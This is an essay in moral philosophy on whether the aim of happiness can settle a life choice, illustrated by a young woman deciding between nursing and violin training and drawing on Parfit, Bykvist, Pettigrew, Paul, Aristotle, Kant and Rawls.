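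Most people would refuse, and would regret the addiction if somebody forced it on them. But their dislike of being addicted might be much weaker than the desire they would have every morning. Suppose that each day, satisfying the morning desire counts for 9 and the frustrated wish to be free of the drug counts for minus 3, a net gain of 6. A theory that adds up satisfactions, which Parfit calls Summative, then implies that forcing the addiction on them made them better off.

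Parfit argues against ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain has an intense desire for it to stop, and she would prefer not to have that desire, since without it she wouldn't be in pain. If her desire didn't count, her agony couldn't be bad for her.

Bykvist's distinction between preferring something and positively favouring it may work better. He prefers not having a headache to having one, but he is neutral about being without a headache and dislikes having one. If every satisfied preference added something good to life, he could improve his life by creating preferences against headaches and then not having any. He therefore counts only what a person positively favours. If the addict merely wants to avoid going without the drug, the injections add nothing to the total, and the addiction is no benefit. But if the drug made the injections attractive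 to the addict, while still giving him no pleasure, they would raise the total again.

Instead of adding up desires, Parfit himself thinks we should consider only a person's "global" preferences, which are about her whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction both before and after the injection. The morning desires don't count separately, because you took them into account when you formed that preference. Parfit argues the same way about length of life. Suppose that each year of a magnificent life counts for 100 and each year of a life barely worth living counts for 1. Fifty magnificent years come to 5,000, so the life barely worth living has the higher total if it lasts more than 5,000 years. Parfit thinks he would probably prefer the fifty years, whichever life he was leading.

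This seems right, and it could help Ana with some careers. If a job would set her an easy target every morning and make her long to hit it, she could turn it down, however many targets she would hit. But in Parfit's examples the person has the same global preference whichever way her life goes. Ana's ratings are already about whole lives, and they reverse depending on which life she leads. Appealing to global preferences therefore avoids a wrong answer about addiction but doesn't settle her choice between nursing and the violin.

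A related worry is that the desire-satisfaction view seems to imply that a self-interested person should be neutral between satisfying a desire she has and replacing it with an equally strong one that she then satisfies. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, calls this the problem of prudential neutrality. Suppose Ana badly wants to study the violin, but the conservatoire rejects her. She could practise for a year and get in at the second attempt, or she could take a pill that made her want a nursing place just as much, and then accept the one she already has. If the satisfactions come to the same amount, the view gives her no reason to prefer practising.

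A forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, describes a stronger pill, which would make a happy person abandon her goals, her career and the people she loves, but would raise her satisfaction over her lifetime. The post suggests that the pill could be worse for her if she prefers to honour her present attachments. I think we can accept this about her family without accepting it about every desire. Someone who has spent three years in love with a person who can't stand him might reasonably want a pill that ended that love.

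### Contentment with almost anything

People's desires can change without pills. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they were sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive. They form when a person adjusts her desires to what she can get, usually without noticing, rather than by deliberately training herself to want something. If conservatoires hadn't admitted women, Ana might never have wanted to play professionally. On the desire-satisfaction view, the ban would then not have made her worse off, because it would have frustrated none of her desires.

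MacIntyre makes a broader version of this point in *A Short History of Ethics*. People are so malleable, he says, that others can condition them to accept and be satisfied with almost anything. So the fact that people are happy with their lot never shows that their lot is what it ought to be. We can always ask what they have given up for that happiness, and he thinks it may be their freedom to make their own choices.

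Later approval is weak evidence for the same reason. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for governments that "nudge" people towards certain choices. Roughly, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul noticed that a nudge may pass this test only because it led to an experience that changed the person's values. If a careers adviser nudges Ana into nursing, she will thank him in ten years. But she would also have thanked him for nudging her towards the violin, so her thanks don't show that he was right.

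This complaint differs from MacIntyre's complaint that the injunction to pursue happiness gives no guidance. Consulting the desires she will have gives Ana no answer she can use before choosing, but adding up satisfactions may give her a clear one. In the case of Parfit's drug, the answer is to take it. If a government could either give people what they want or condition them to want what they have, the same calculation might favour conditioning because it was cheaper. So MacIntyre can't dismiss this version of the view as empty and has to say that it is wrong.

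The two failures also need different remedies. A criterion that gives no answer here can still be a good one for other choices, and Ana can supplement it with another principle. If a criterion gives wrong answers, adding a principle to break ties won't help, because the criterion already ranks one option above the other.

It is harder to say which adaptations make a person's satisfaction suspect. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess has adapted her desires to her circumstances, and we would normally admire her for it. Ana's training will condition her too. There may be as much satisfaction in these cases as in the fox's, so the desire-satisfaction view can't distinguish them by amount.

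A common suggestion is to count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. On this view, someone who doesn't know that conservatoires exist would not count as content without one. But information may not be enough. Parfit borrows Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass on various lawns. The man knows he could make great progress in some useful part of applied mathematics, but he still prefers counting grass.

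Bykvist adds that informed selves may still disagree. If Ana wants to be a nurse only on condition that she will still want it later, learning about her later desires may change her mind. But ideals don't usually come with that condition. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if he will by then have become dishonest and stopped caring. Ana may think the same way about helping the sick, and as a violinist she may come to think that way about music, so both selves could know all the facts and keep their ideals.

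According to Parfit, Sidgwick dealt with irrational desires by saying that a person's good is what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. This excludes the grass, but it assumes that some things are worth desiring and others aren't. Bykvist makes the same criticism of defining ideal desires as desires for what is objectively desirable, since the desires then become "an idle wheel". If Ana knew which things were worth desiring, she could choose her training on that basis, without considering her desires.

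### Bykvist's rule

A hedonist who thinks pleasure is a definite feeling avoids much of this trouble, because he can compare the two trainings without consulting Ana's desires. He can also reject Parfit's drug, because the injections aren't pleasant. But if conditioned people feel good, he has to count that in favour of conditioning them. He also has to say that Ana's desires matter only for the feelings they lead to. Philosophers who think her desires matter in themselves have looked for a better way to handle the grid.

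Bykvist's rule is to compare how much Ana would favour nursing if she were a nurse with how much she would favour the violin if she were a violinist. Her attitudes in each possible life count only towards the evaluation of that life. He calls this thinking diagonally, because the relevant numbers lie on a diagonal of the grid. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, had already applied the idea to what a self-interested person ought to do, and concluded that it doesn't matter how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it.

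He supports the rule by showing that two attractive principles conflict. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The second is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the life she prefers is better for her. Suppose Ana's ratings are as follows, with positive numbers for a life she would favour, negative numbers for one she would dislike, and zero for indifference.

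| | Life as a nurse | Life as a violinist |
|---|---|---|
| Ana the nurse | 6 | 8 |
| Ana the violinist | −2 | 0 |

Ana would prefer the violin whichever life she led. As a nurse she would rate the violin 8 and nursing 6, and as a violinist she would rate them 0 and −2. By the second principle, the violin is therefore better for her. But she would favour her life if she were a nurse and be indifferent to it if she were a violinist. By the first principle, nursing is good for her and the violin isn't, so the violin can't be better.

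Bykvist keeps the first principle and gives up the second. His rule favours nursing by 6 to 0, which is the more sensible result. As a nurse, Ana likes her life, though she suspects that she would have liked another even more. As a violinist, she doesn't care about her life, except that she prefers it to being a nurse.

A critic might worry that the nurse would be full of regret. Bykvist replies that her rating is for her life as a whole, including whatever regret it contains, so the 6 already allows for it. He also shows that the second principle can send a person round in a circle. Add teaching to Ana's options, and suppose her preferences would run like this:

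- As a nurse, she would rank teaching first, then nursing, then the violin.
- As a violinist, she would rank nursing first, then the violin, then teaching.
- As a teacher, she would rank the violin first, then teaching, then nursing.

Both the nurse and the violinist prefer nursing to the violin, so nursing is better than the violin. Both the violinist and the teacher prefer the violin to teaching, so the violin is better than teaching. But both the teacher and the nurse prefer teaching to nursing, so teaching is better than nursing. Each option is worse than one of the others, even though each self has a consistent ranking.

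Bykvist's rule still requires comparing the strength of attitudes between possible selves. He points out that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, even if we disagree about what the comparisons mean. The rule needs no common scale when someone would like one life and dislike the other. This exception covers people for whom a career would be a disaster, but probably not Ana, who would favour either life once she was leading it. The diagonal numbers in her original grid are both 10, so the rule gives a tie if the scale is sound and no answer otherwise.

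Without further restrictions, the rule would also favour conditioning, since a prisoner whose guards had taught him to love his cell might rate his life at 10. Bykvist rules this out by assuming that the preferences in his grids are rational, autonomous and authentic. That assumption is reasonable in a paper about a different problem, but anyone who wants to use the rule must be able to distinguish autonomous desires from conditioned ones, and can't do so by how strong they are.

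### Pettigrew's rule

Bykvist's rule gives no weight to what Ana wants at 18, but Pettigrew thinks all of a person's selves may deserve some weight. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and asks how that group should decide. If a group's leader relied only on his own values, the other members could complain. But the leader can rely on his own beliefs if they take account of everyone's evidence, because all the members aim to have true beliefs. So Ana should use her present beliefs and a weighted average of her values at different times.

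Suppose that we have a common scale, that Ana at 18 rates nursing 6 and the violin 7, and that the nurse would rate her own life at 10 while the violinist would rate hers at 9. If *w* is the weight that Ana gives to her present self and the rest goes to her later self, the scores are:

Nursing: 6*w* + 10(1 − *w*)

Violin: 7*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

| Weight on Ana at 18 | Nursing | Violin |
|---|---|---|
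| 0.3 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

Ana should become a nurse if she gives her present self less than half the weight, and a violinist if she gives it more than half. The rule guides her choice once she has settled on a weight, and it can favour a training she doesn't currently prefer. But the advice to satisfy her desires doesn't specify a weight. Pettigrew devotes about a third of his book to how people should set the weights, and one of his cases shows why the question needs so much discussion. A woman wanted for years to be in a band, but she has lost that desire completely and is now committed to physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. It isn't obvious whether she owes anything to her past self, who practised for years.

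Pettigrew also admits that the result may depend on how finely we describe the options. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a child, Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. As he becomes more confident that she is one or the other, he will value having that kind of child more and the other kind less. If he describes the outcome as being Sophie's parent, its value to him is 2 at every stage of his life, against 1 for not adopting, so he should adopt. If he treats "introvert" and "extrovert" as separate outcomes and gives three stages equal weight, adopting scores 0, so he shouldn't.

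The score falls because the finer description takes his mistakes into account. When Sophie is an introvert but the early evidence suggests otherwise, the average includes a self who has come to want an extrovert and values her introversion at −10. Pettigrew's solution is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the chooser's selves will ever care about. The rule then gives a single answer, but the chooser must foresee which details will matter to him as well as what he will want. Ana would have to know at 18 whether she will one day care about the difference between a children's ward and a surgical one.

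### Values that cannot be known in advance

L. A. Paul doubts that people can foresee even the broad outlines. She argues that we can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and her best-known example is becoming a parent. Such an experience may also change our values, in which case Paul calls it personally transformative. If Ana can't know what it is like to care for dying patients until she has done it, she can't now say how much she will value a life spent partly doing it. Parfit avoids this difficulty in his example by assuming he knows what the party and *King Lear* would be like. That is a fair assumption about an evening, but Paul thinks it may be impossible to know what a life would be like.

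Paul's objection would leave the rows for Ana's future selves blank, so neither Bykvist's rule nor Pettigrew's could be applied. The natural reply is that Ana can be uncertain about her future values, just as she is about the weather. Pettigrew's framework allows for this, because his possible states of the world include the values that a person would have in them. Ana doesn't need to imagine what nursing is like to have some idea of how likely she is to take to it. Suppose that, after talking to many nurses who were once like her, she thinks there is a 60% chance that she would rate the life at 10 and a 40% chance that she would rate it at 3. She also thinks the violin would be a 10 or a 5 with equal probability. The expected ratings are then 7.2 for nursing and 7.5 for the violin, and she can put these figures into the rule.

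Paul has replied that there is something inauthentic about making one of the largest decisions of your life by consulting figures about other people. She suggests that we can instead choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who we will become. This might appeal to Ana, but she would discover something whether she trained as a nurse or as a violinist, so she couldn't choose between them by curiosity alone. The nurses' testimony might help her choose. If nine out of ten of those who resembled her had left within a year, she would be foolish to ignore it, and she could take it into account while still deciding for herself how much her present love of the violin should count.

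## Happiness as the whole of a person's aims

In its older sense, "happiness" means success in life as a whole and covers everything a person has reason to aim at. Aristotle called this *eudaimonia*. Early in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that nearly everyone gives the highest good this name, but that they disagree about what it is, and that most people give a different account of it from the wise.

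Smith (2026), in *The Rich Complexity of Eudaimonism*, finds that the rival schools of ancient philosophy agreed on the form of happiness but disagreed about its content. They agreed, for instance, that happiness is stable and that people want it only for its own sake. But Socrates, Aristotle and the Stoics placed it in virtue, while Epicurus and the Sceptics placed it in tranquillity.

If Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, is right that eudaimonia means something like "the best possible life", it is easy to explain why people agree on it as an aim, since nobody wants a worse life. But Ana's uncle and grandmother could both tell her to choose the best possible life, one meaning nursing and the other the violin. The term is too broad to settle her choice, and it was already that broad in the fourth century BC, so its breadth isn't a modern corruption.

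The form alone rules out a few answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, Aristotle assumes that the highest good is desirable for itself and not for the sake of anything else, and that everything else is desirable for its sake. Wealth fails this test because people want it for what it buys. If Ana wanted to be an accountant only for the salary, she would have to ask what the salary was for. But she could want to nurse, or to play, for its own sake, so the test doesn't help her choose between them.

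### One ruling aim or many

Aristotle compares people who know the highest good to archers who have a mark to aim at. That mark could be either a dominant end or an inclusive end, a distinction Hardie (1965) introduced in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*. A dominant end is a single supreme aim, like the one Rawls's hedonist was looking for. An inclusive end is made up of a person's other ends, suitably ordered, and is not a further end beside them.

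Hardie thought Aristotle had confused planning one's life with letting a single aim control it. Aristotle says it is very foolish not to organise one's life with a view to some end, such as honour, reputation, wealth or culture. But a person can plan her life without letting any one of these control it. Hardie suggests Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel as examples of a ruling passion, and he thinks such people are exceptional. Most people who plan at all notice that some of their aims matter more than others, that some require sacrifices, and that some conflict, and they try to achieve the important ones as fully as they can.

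Hardie thinks Aristotle should have meant by happiness the whole of a person's aims. Aristotle came close to this when he said that happiness can't be one good among others, because adding even the smallest good to it would then make it better. But according to Hardie, Aristotle's explicit view makes philosophy the dominant end, and Hardie thinks even philosophy isn't worth losing everything else.

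Ackrill finds more of the inclusive view in Aristotle's text. He takes the most final end to be one that nobody seeks for the sake of anything else, because it includes all the final ends. He compares the included ends to putting, which is part of playing golf, whereas driving to the course is only a means to playing. Ana could likewise play the violin both for its own sake and for the sake of a happy life, if playing were part of that life.

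In a key sentence, Aristotle concludes that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue and, if there are several virtues, in accordance with "the best and most complete". Ackrill takes this phrase to mean all the virtues together, because Aristotle describes virtue as a whole with parts in the parallel passage of the *Eudemian Ethics*. Hardie takes it to mean theoretical wisdom, which fits Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle says that perfect happiness is contemplation.

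Ackrill conceded that Aristotle never explains how to combine Book X with the rest of the work. Richard Kraut, who rejects the inclusive reading, denies that they conflict. On his view, happiness consists in contemplation alone, and courage and generosity belong in a happy life because they are for the sake of contemplation. According to *From the Dilemmatic Problem to the Conjunctive Problem of Happiness*, neither side has persuaded the other. Ackrill's allies doubt that someone who acts generously for the sake of contemplation is being fully virtuous, while their opponents accuse them of diluting Aristotle's devotion to contemplation.

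Whichever reading of Aristotle is right, only the dominant-end reading would rank Ana's options. Suppose nursing would leave her twelve hours a week for philosophy and astronomy, and an orchestra would leave her three. If happiness is contemplation, she should become a nurse, regardless of how she feels about it. If happiness is inclusive, she has to decide how large a place to give music, useful work and study before she knows what her happiness would consist of.

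Hardie saw that this decision requires thinking that Aristotle's official account of deliberation leaves out. Aristotle says that we deliberate about means, not ends, working backwards from the end as a geometer does from the figure he wants to construct. But he also discusses what a person should be willing to endure, and for what gain. One example is Alcmaeon, who killed his mother on his father's instructions because he would otherwise have faced death. Aristotle thinks this was plainly wrong. Someone in Alcmaeon's position has to decide which of his ends he may sacrifice for which others, rather than find the most efficient means to an end he has already settled on.

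### Kant on counsels and commands

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that everyone necessarily has happiness as an end. He also thought that a rational person who wills an end wills the indispensable means within her power. For example, if Ana wants to divide a line into two equal parts by a reliable method, she must draw two arcs from its endpoints. Kant says in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that instructions for becoming happy would bind us in the same way, if only we had a definite concept of happiness.

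Kant thinks we have no definite idea of happiness. Happiness requires the greatest possible well-being now and in every future condition, but we learn what contributes to it only from experience. So although everyone wants to be happy, nobody can say definitely and consistently what he really wants. For example, a man who wants wealth may bring worry and envy on himself. If he wants knowledge, he may only see more clearly evils that were hidden from him and that he can't avoid, or he may acquire new needs when his desires already trouble him enough. A long life might be a long misery. Even good health has its dangers, because discomfort has often kept people from excesses that perfect health would have allowed.

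Kant calls happiness "an ideal not of reason but of imagination" and says a person would have to be omniscient to know what would make him truly happy. Since nobody is, rules of prudence can't be commands, only advice about such things as diet, frugality, politeness and restraint, which experience has shown to promote well-being on average.

Kant's argument combines two difficulties. One is ignorance of consequences, as when the rich man fails to foresee the envy. The other is that happiness may have no definite object, so that even a person who foresaw everything couldn't say which outcome was happier. To separate them, suppose Ana had a complete account of both her possible lives. If happiness were Bentham's sensation, she could add up the amounts and choose. But if it is the whole of her aims, she could know that one life would be useful and tiring and the other poor and full of music,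 and still not know which was happier. More facts wouldn't help, because she would still have to decide what to count and how much weight to give it.

Most of Kant's examples illustrate ignorance, and his remark about omniscience suggests that it was his main worry. But ignorance can't explain why happiness is a special case. Kant contrasts counsels of prudence with rules of skill, such as a physician's rules for curing a patient, yet a physician can't be certain that her treatment will work either. Kant could reply that her task ends when the patient recovers, whereas the consequences that affect a person's happiness never end. This makes prudence harder than medicine, but it doesn't make it a different kind of problem.

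Pursuing happiness differs in kind from curing a patient, because the physician knows what would count as a cure, while happiness has no definite object. Kant also seems to recognise this difficulty when he says that a counsel is valid only if a particular person counts this or that towards his happiness. His example of knowledge involves the same difficulty, since if learning gives a man new needs, it changes what he wants as well as what he gets. Training would affect Ana in the same way.

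The two difficulties need different remedies. Ana can reduce her ignorance by talking to nurses and musicians, and she can rely on averages where she can't find out about herself, but neither will settle what she should count as part of her happiness. Kant observes that parents make a similar mistake. They don't know what ends their child will have, so they have him learn many skills that might be useful, but they commonly neglect to train his judgement about which ends are worth having.

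Kant's conclusion is also much weaker than MacIntyre's. Someone who can't be commanded to do a thing may still have good reason to do it. If Ana is tempted to borrow heavily for a finer violin before she has a job, the counsel of frugality gives her a reason not to that doesn't rest on her existing preference. Such counsels are most useful where people's aims overlap, since debt and poor health interfere with almost any plan. They are less useful for choosing between nursing and the violin, because they are based on what works best on average, which depends on what the people in that average counted as happiness.

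### Why happiness cannot choose the plan

Rawls accepts the inclusive view. In section 83 of *A Theory of Justice*, he says a person is happy only if her rational plan is going well and she has good reason to be confident that her success will continue. Happiness therefore involves both achievement and a state of mind. By this definition, an author who rejoices because she wrongly believes a publisher has accepted her life's work isn't happy.

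On this account, saints and heroes can be happy without pursuing happiness. A woman who devotes her life to famine relief is happy if the relief work goes well, even though her aim is to feed people. The same holds for everyone else. Happiness is what Ana has when her plan as a whole is succeeding, rather than one aim in the plan that competes with music or friendship for her time.

So she can't use this definition to choose between the plans. She would be happy as a nurse if nursing went well and happy as a violinist if the violin went well, so "Choose the plan whose success would make you happy" applies to both. The definition does let her reject a plan that is bound to fail, such as a soloist's career if she has a permanently injured wrist. She could also choose the plan most likely to succeed, but that would often be the least ambitious one.

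Reidy (2014), in *Dominant end theories*, notes that Rawls denies that a person needs a dominant end for her happiness to have meaningful content. Once Ana has adopted a plan, whether she is happy is a fairly definite question, and the answer can guide smaller choices. If she has decided to be a nurse who also plays chamber music, she has a reason to turn down a hospital job that would take up every evening. But the idea of happiness doesn't give her this kind of help in choosing the plan itself.

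Rawls offers three principles for that decision and illustrates them with a choice between a holiday in Paris and one in Rome. The traveller should choose the most effective means to her aims. If she can do everything in Paris that she wants to do in Rome, and something else too, she should go to Paris. She should also go to Paris if both cities offer the same things, but some are more likely to work out in Paris and none are less likely. Rawls calls these counting principles because she can apply them by counting aims and comparing chances, without asking how strongly she desires each thing. They don't settle the choice if she wants to see both the most famous church in Christendom, which is in Rome, and the most famous museum, which is in Paris.

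Rawls applies the principles to careers as well, and agrees with MacIntyre that people choosing a profession are choosing their future desires. The principle of inclusiveness favours a plan that achieves all of another plan's aims and some further ones. It is harder to defend when people are choosing their desires. Ana might say that she loses nothing by never developing an interest in chamber music, since she won't have a desire for it that goes unsatisfied. Rawls replies that a person's happiness depends partly on the proportion of her aims that she achieves, and that adding further achievable aims tends to raise this proportion.

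This reply would also imply that adding trivial aims could make someone happier. Suppose Ana would achieve eight of her ten aims, or 80%. If she acquired ten trivial aims, such as touching a particular lamp-post every morning, and achieved them all, her total would be eighteen out of twenty, or 90%. It is hard to believe that this would make her happier. Rawls has a better reply in his Aristotelian Principle, which holds that, other things being equal, people enjoy exercising their developed abilities, and enjoy it more the more complex those abilities are. Chamber music, unlike touching lamp-posts, would give Ana something difficult to become good at. But nursing and the violin both require fine distinctions, so the principle won't settle her choice of career.

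### Vague or fanatical

A dominant end would remove this difficulty, because Ana could treat every other aim as a means to it. Rawls says people who believe in such an end want a method of choice that a person can follow for herself, that applies to every decision, and that is guaranteed to find the best option if she has enough information and can do the calculations. Tossing a coin meets the first two requirements but not the third. Rawls thinks we have no method that meets all three.

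His example of a dominant end comes from Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who held that everyone should aim to serve God and thereby save his soul. Health is preferable to sickness, and a long life to a short one, only if it serves this end. Loyola wanted people to be as indifferent to everything else as balanced scales, ready to tip whichever way would bring more glory to God. Such a life need not be grim, since Aquinas, who took the vision of God to be the final end, allowed play and amusements as long as they didn't interfere with it.

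Rawls objects that serving God above all else seems a reasonable end only because so much of it is unspecified. If God is a moral being, he presumably wants people to be just, kind and truthful, and perhaps to use their talents. Suppose Ana adopts this end. Where neither revelation nor reason makes God's wishes clear, she must ask whether he would rather she dressed wounds or played Bach, which is the question she started with. When the end is definite, Rawls objects to it as he did to power, wealth and pleasure. Ana could follow such an end, but only by sacrificing her friends whenever that would bring her slightly more of it. Rawls says the self is then "disfigured and put in the service of one of its ends".

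This is an appeal to our judgement more than a proof. Rawls admits that subordinating everything to one end doesn't violate the counting principles, and says only that it strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad. Loyola would hardly have been persuaded, since he knew what he was asking people to give up. But most of us, like Hardie, don't think any one good is worth losing all the others.

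A person can also give absolute priority to a definite aim that she is able to meet in full, though Rawls's definition of a dominant end excludes such aims. Suppose Ana puts her grandmother's care before everything else. This isn't fanatical, because once her grandmother has what she needs, Ana can do as she likes with the rest of her time. A dominant end in Rawls's sense is never finally achieved, so a person who has one must always keep advancing it. But because Ana's aim can be met in full, it also leaves many decisions open. If either career would pay for her grandmother's care, she can't use this aim to choose between them.

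### Rawls's way out

Rawls gives justice this kind of priority. In his theory, the principles of justice are those that people would agree on if they had to choose the terms of their cooperation without knowing their own final aims. These principles protect equal basic liberties, among other things, and take precedence over everyone's plans, so a person whose plan conflicts with them must revise it. Within these limits, she is free to work out her own good. *Rawls on Hedonism and Social Choice* (2012), a blog post, compares this to Kant's view that people must pursue happiness within moral limits.

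The order matters because a utilitarian derives the right from the good, so any vagueness in the good carries over to the right. If nobody can say how much playing the violin adds to Ana's happiness, a utilitarian can't say how much of her practising the neighbours should put up with. Rawls calls the remaining indeterminacy "relatively innocuous" because, in his theory, just institutions settle what Ana and her neighbours may demand of each other, whether or not she has made up her mind about music.

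He also points out that nobody has to invent a life from nothing. Societies contain associations whose ideals many people have tried out, sometimes over generations. Ana is choosing between nursing and the violin, rather than among countless imaginable lives, partly because hospitals and conservatoires already exist.

Rawls uses deliberative rationality, an idea he adapts from Sidgwick, to choose among the plans that justice permits. The best plan for a person is the one she would choose after careful reflection if she knew all the relevant facts and had fully imagined what it would be like to carry out each plan. Real people fall short of this, so Rawls advises them to keep their options open until they know the relevant facts, not to discount a future aim merely because it lies in the future, and to ask where their desires came from. An aversion may go back to a childhood accident, and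 a craving may be an overreaction to earlier deprivation. It is also rational to stop deliberating when finding a better plan probably wouldn't be worth the extra effort.

Ana might ask whether she could defer her nursing place for a year, or discover that she dislikes hospitals only because she was frightened in one at the age of six. But both careers are compatible with justice, neither achieves all the aims of the other, and she may still have doubts after all her questions. At that point, Rawls says, "we must finally choose for ourselves", relying on our own knowledge of what we want and how much we want it. He doesn't consider this a defect, because he doesn't assume that each person has only one rational good. If Ana's plan meets his standard, and she carries it out and finds it worthwhile, he thinks there are no grounds for saying that she should have done something else.

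That may be true, but it is less reassuring to someone of 18 than to someone of 60. The indeterminacy is harmless to Ana's neighbours, whose rights don't depend on her decision, but the decision will affect most of her own waking hours. Rawls also says that we choose between future desires in the light of our present ones, which again raises the question of how much weight the 18-year-old should have against the nurse or violinist she will become. His rule against discounting the future forbids her to ignore that later self merely because it is in the future, but the rule doesn't settle what to do when the two selves disagree about what matters.

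## How a broad end is made specific

Rawls leaves Ana to choose for herself once she knows the facts. Other philosophers think she still has reasoning to do at that point, because "be happy" is only where deliberation starts. On their view, a person makes a broad end more definite while she deliberates, and the more definite end then guides her choice. MacIntyre's complaint would then be like a builder's complaint that he can't lay bricks from the words "a family house" before a client and an architect have turned them into a plan.

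### Deliberating about ends

This reply assumes that people can reason about what to aim at as well as how to get it. Aristotle seems to deny this when he says that we deliberate about means, not ends. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of an essay, *Deliberation Is of Ends*. Suppose a committee has to draft a good constitution. Most of its work is deciding what a good constitution would be, which it has to do before it can look for means to that end.

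David Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, thinks Aristotle's remark is less restrictive than it looks. Aristotle says we deliberate about what is "toward the end", a phrase Wiggins thinks has two meanings. A cloak is toward the end of keeping warm because it causes warmth. But a thing can also be toward an end by being part of it, so that having the thing already counts as achieving some or all of the end. Ana's salary would help cause her happiness, whereas an evening of string quartets might be part of it. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle regarded finding and specifying the end as an intellectual problem and a task for practical wisdom.

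Some scholars object that for Aristotle nature fixes our ends. On their reading, we can reflect on our ends but can't deliberate about them, because deliberation concerns only what is in our power. Ana doesn't need to settle this dispute as long as she can reason about her end, whether that reasoning is called reflection or deliberation.

Elijah Millgram gives an everyday example of such reasoning in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*. A shopper sets out to buy a blender and, after some thought, decides on a food processor. The food processor isn't a means to having a blender, so a philosopher who believes that all practical reasoning is about means has to say that the shopper wanted a glitzy kitchen appliance all along. If she changes her mind again and buys expensive spices, he has to say that she wanted excitement in the kitchen. Each change of mind forces him to attribute a more general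 desire to her, and he will probably end up with a desire for happiness, which Millgram calls a "dummy goal" with no content of its own.

This may better explain how philosophers came to use "happiness" so broadly than MacIntyre's story about embarrassed hedonists does. If people can revise and refine their ends, we can explain what the shopper did without such a general desire.

### What the added clauses do

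Henry Richardson's *Specifying ends* (1994) gives the fullest account of how people refine their ends. Richardson treats specification as a relation between two ends or norms, distinct from both deducing an action from a rule and finding a means to an end.

A specification adds clauses to the broader norm about what to do, where, when, how, or with whom. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the broader one, and the added clauses must be relevant to the broader norm. "Have lunch with your grandmother every Sunday" specifies "Spend time with your grandmother". "Buy a car" doesn't, because Ana could buy a car and never visit her grandmother; at most, the car is a means of doing so. "Have lunch with your grandmother every Sunday in a green hat" also fails, because the hat is irrelevant to spending time with her grandmother, unless her grandmother cares about it.

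The clauses narrow what counts as achieving the end, so two options that both satisfied the broader norm may not both satisfy the narrower one. The clauses can also remove a conflict. Suppose Ana has told herself to practise every day, and the Sunday visits leave no time for it. If "every day" allowed no exceptions, she would have to break one norm or the other. But Richardson says the norms we start with need not be "absolute", so Ana can take hers to mean every day except Sunday without giving it up.

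She could have changed the visits instead, so she needs a way to tell a good specification from a bad one. Richardson raises this question in his 1986 doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, and points out that a person's other ends, some of which may conflict, bear on how best to specify any one of them. In *Ultimate ends* (1994), he describes real deliberation as a groping search for equilibrium. The test is therefore coherence, which means that a specification gains support if it fits with the person's other ends and helps make sense of them, and loses support if it sets them against each other. Any of the ends may have to change in the process.

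Ana starts with "be happy". She notices that she has been happiest when doing something difficult with other people, and that a summer of practising alone made her miserable. So she takes happiness to include difficult work done with others. This excludes a soloist's life but still permits working on a hospital ward or playing in an orchestra. She also wants to see her grandmother every week and to stop taking money from her parents by the age of 25, and she wouldn't call a life happy if it lacked either. Finally, she doesn't want to lose music altogether.

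| Ana's end | Nursing | Violin |
|---|---|---|
| Be happy | Fits | Fits |
| Be happy in difficult work with other people | Fits | Fits, in an orchestra or a quartet |
| The same, while supporting herself by 25 and seeing her grandmother every week | Fits | Fits only with great luck, because orchestras near home seldom have vacancies |
| The same, while playing chamber music most weeks | Fits, if she can get regular evenings off | Fits only with the same luck |

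Ana hasn't deduced any of this from "be happy". She counts the weekly visits as part of a happy life, not just as a means to some further feeling. The more specific end still favours nursing, and would do so even if she leaned slightly towards the violin. It therefore gives her a basis for choosing other than her existing preference between the two trainings.

She could instead have begun with her teacher's remark that she has a rare gift, and decided that happiness for her meant doing one thing as well as she can. This would fit her ambition and the satisfaction she gets from playing a clean passage. It would conflict with the weekly visits, but she could remove the conflict by telephoning her grandmother every evening instead. She would then have a different coherent set of ends, which would favour the violin.

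### Whether happiness does the guiding

A critic can put a dilemma to Ana. If she can use the idea of happiness to pick the right specification, the idea already had content and didn't need specification to supply it. If she picks it by something else, such as love for her grandmother, then that is her guide, and "happiness" is a name she gives to the result.

Millgram quotes a more exact version of this argument from Sarah Broadie, a scholar of Aristotle, who argues in discussing *eupraxia*, or doing well, that a more definite end can't follow from a less definite one alone. Extra premises don't help much. We can't establish that doing well consists in nursing by adding facts about hospitals, truths of logic, or formal truths about doing well, such as that it lacks nothing. The premise "doing well consists in useful work" would support the conclusion, but then we have to ask how Ana arrived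 at it.

Despite the title of his essay, Kolnai had similar misgivings, and called specification "shot through with arbitrariness" and even deceitful. It could be deceitful if, for example, Ana chose nursing because auditions frighten her and then announced that happiness, properly understood, is useful work near home.

Wiggins could reply that happiness can guide a choice without being a common measure. In a companion essay, *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire*, he denies that values have such a measure but holds that we can still bring any practical question under the idea of eudaimonia. He also reads Aristotle as saying that we wish for the good because we think it good, rather than think it good because we wish for it. If so, Ana can get her specification wrong, and she finds the right one by judging her particular situation well.

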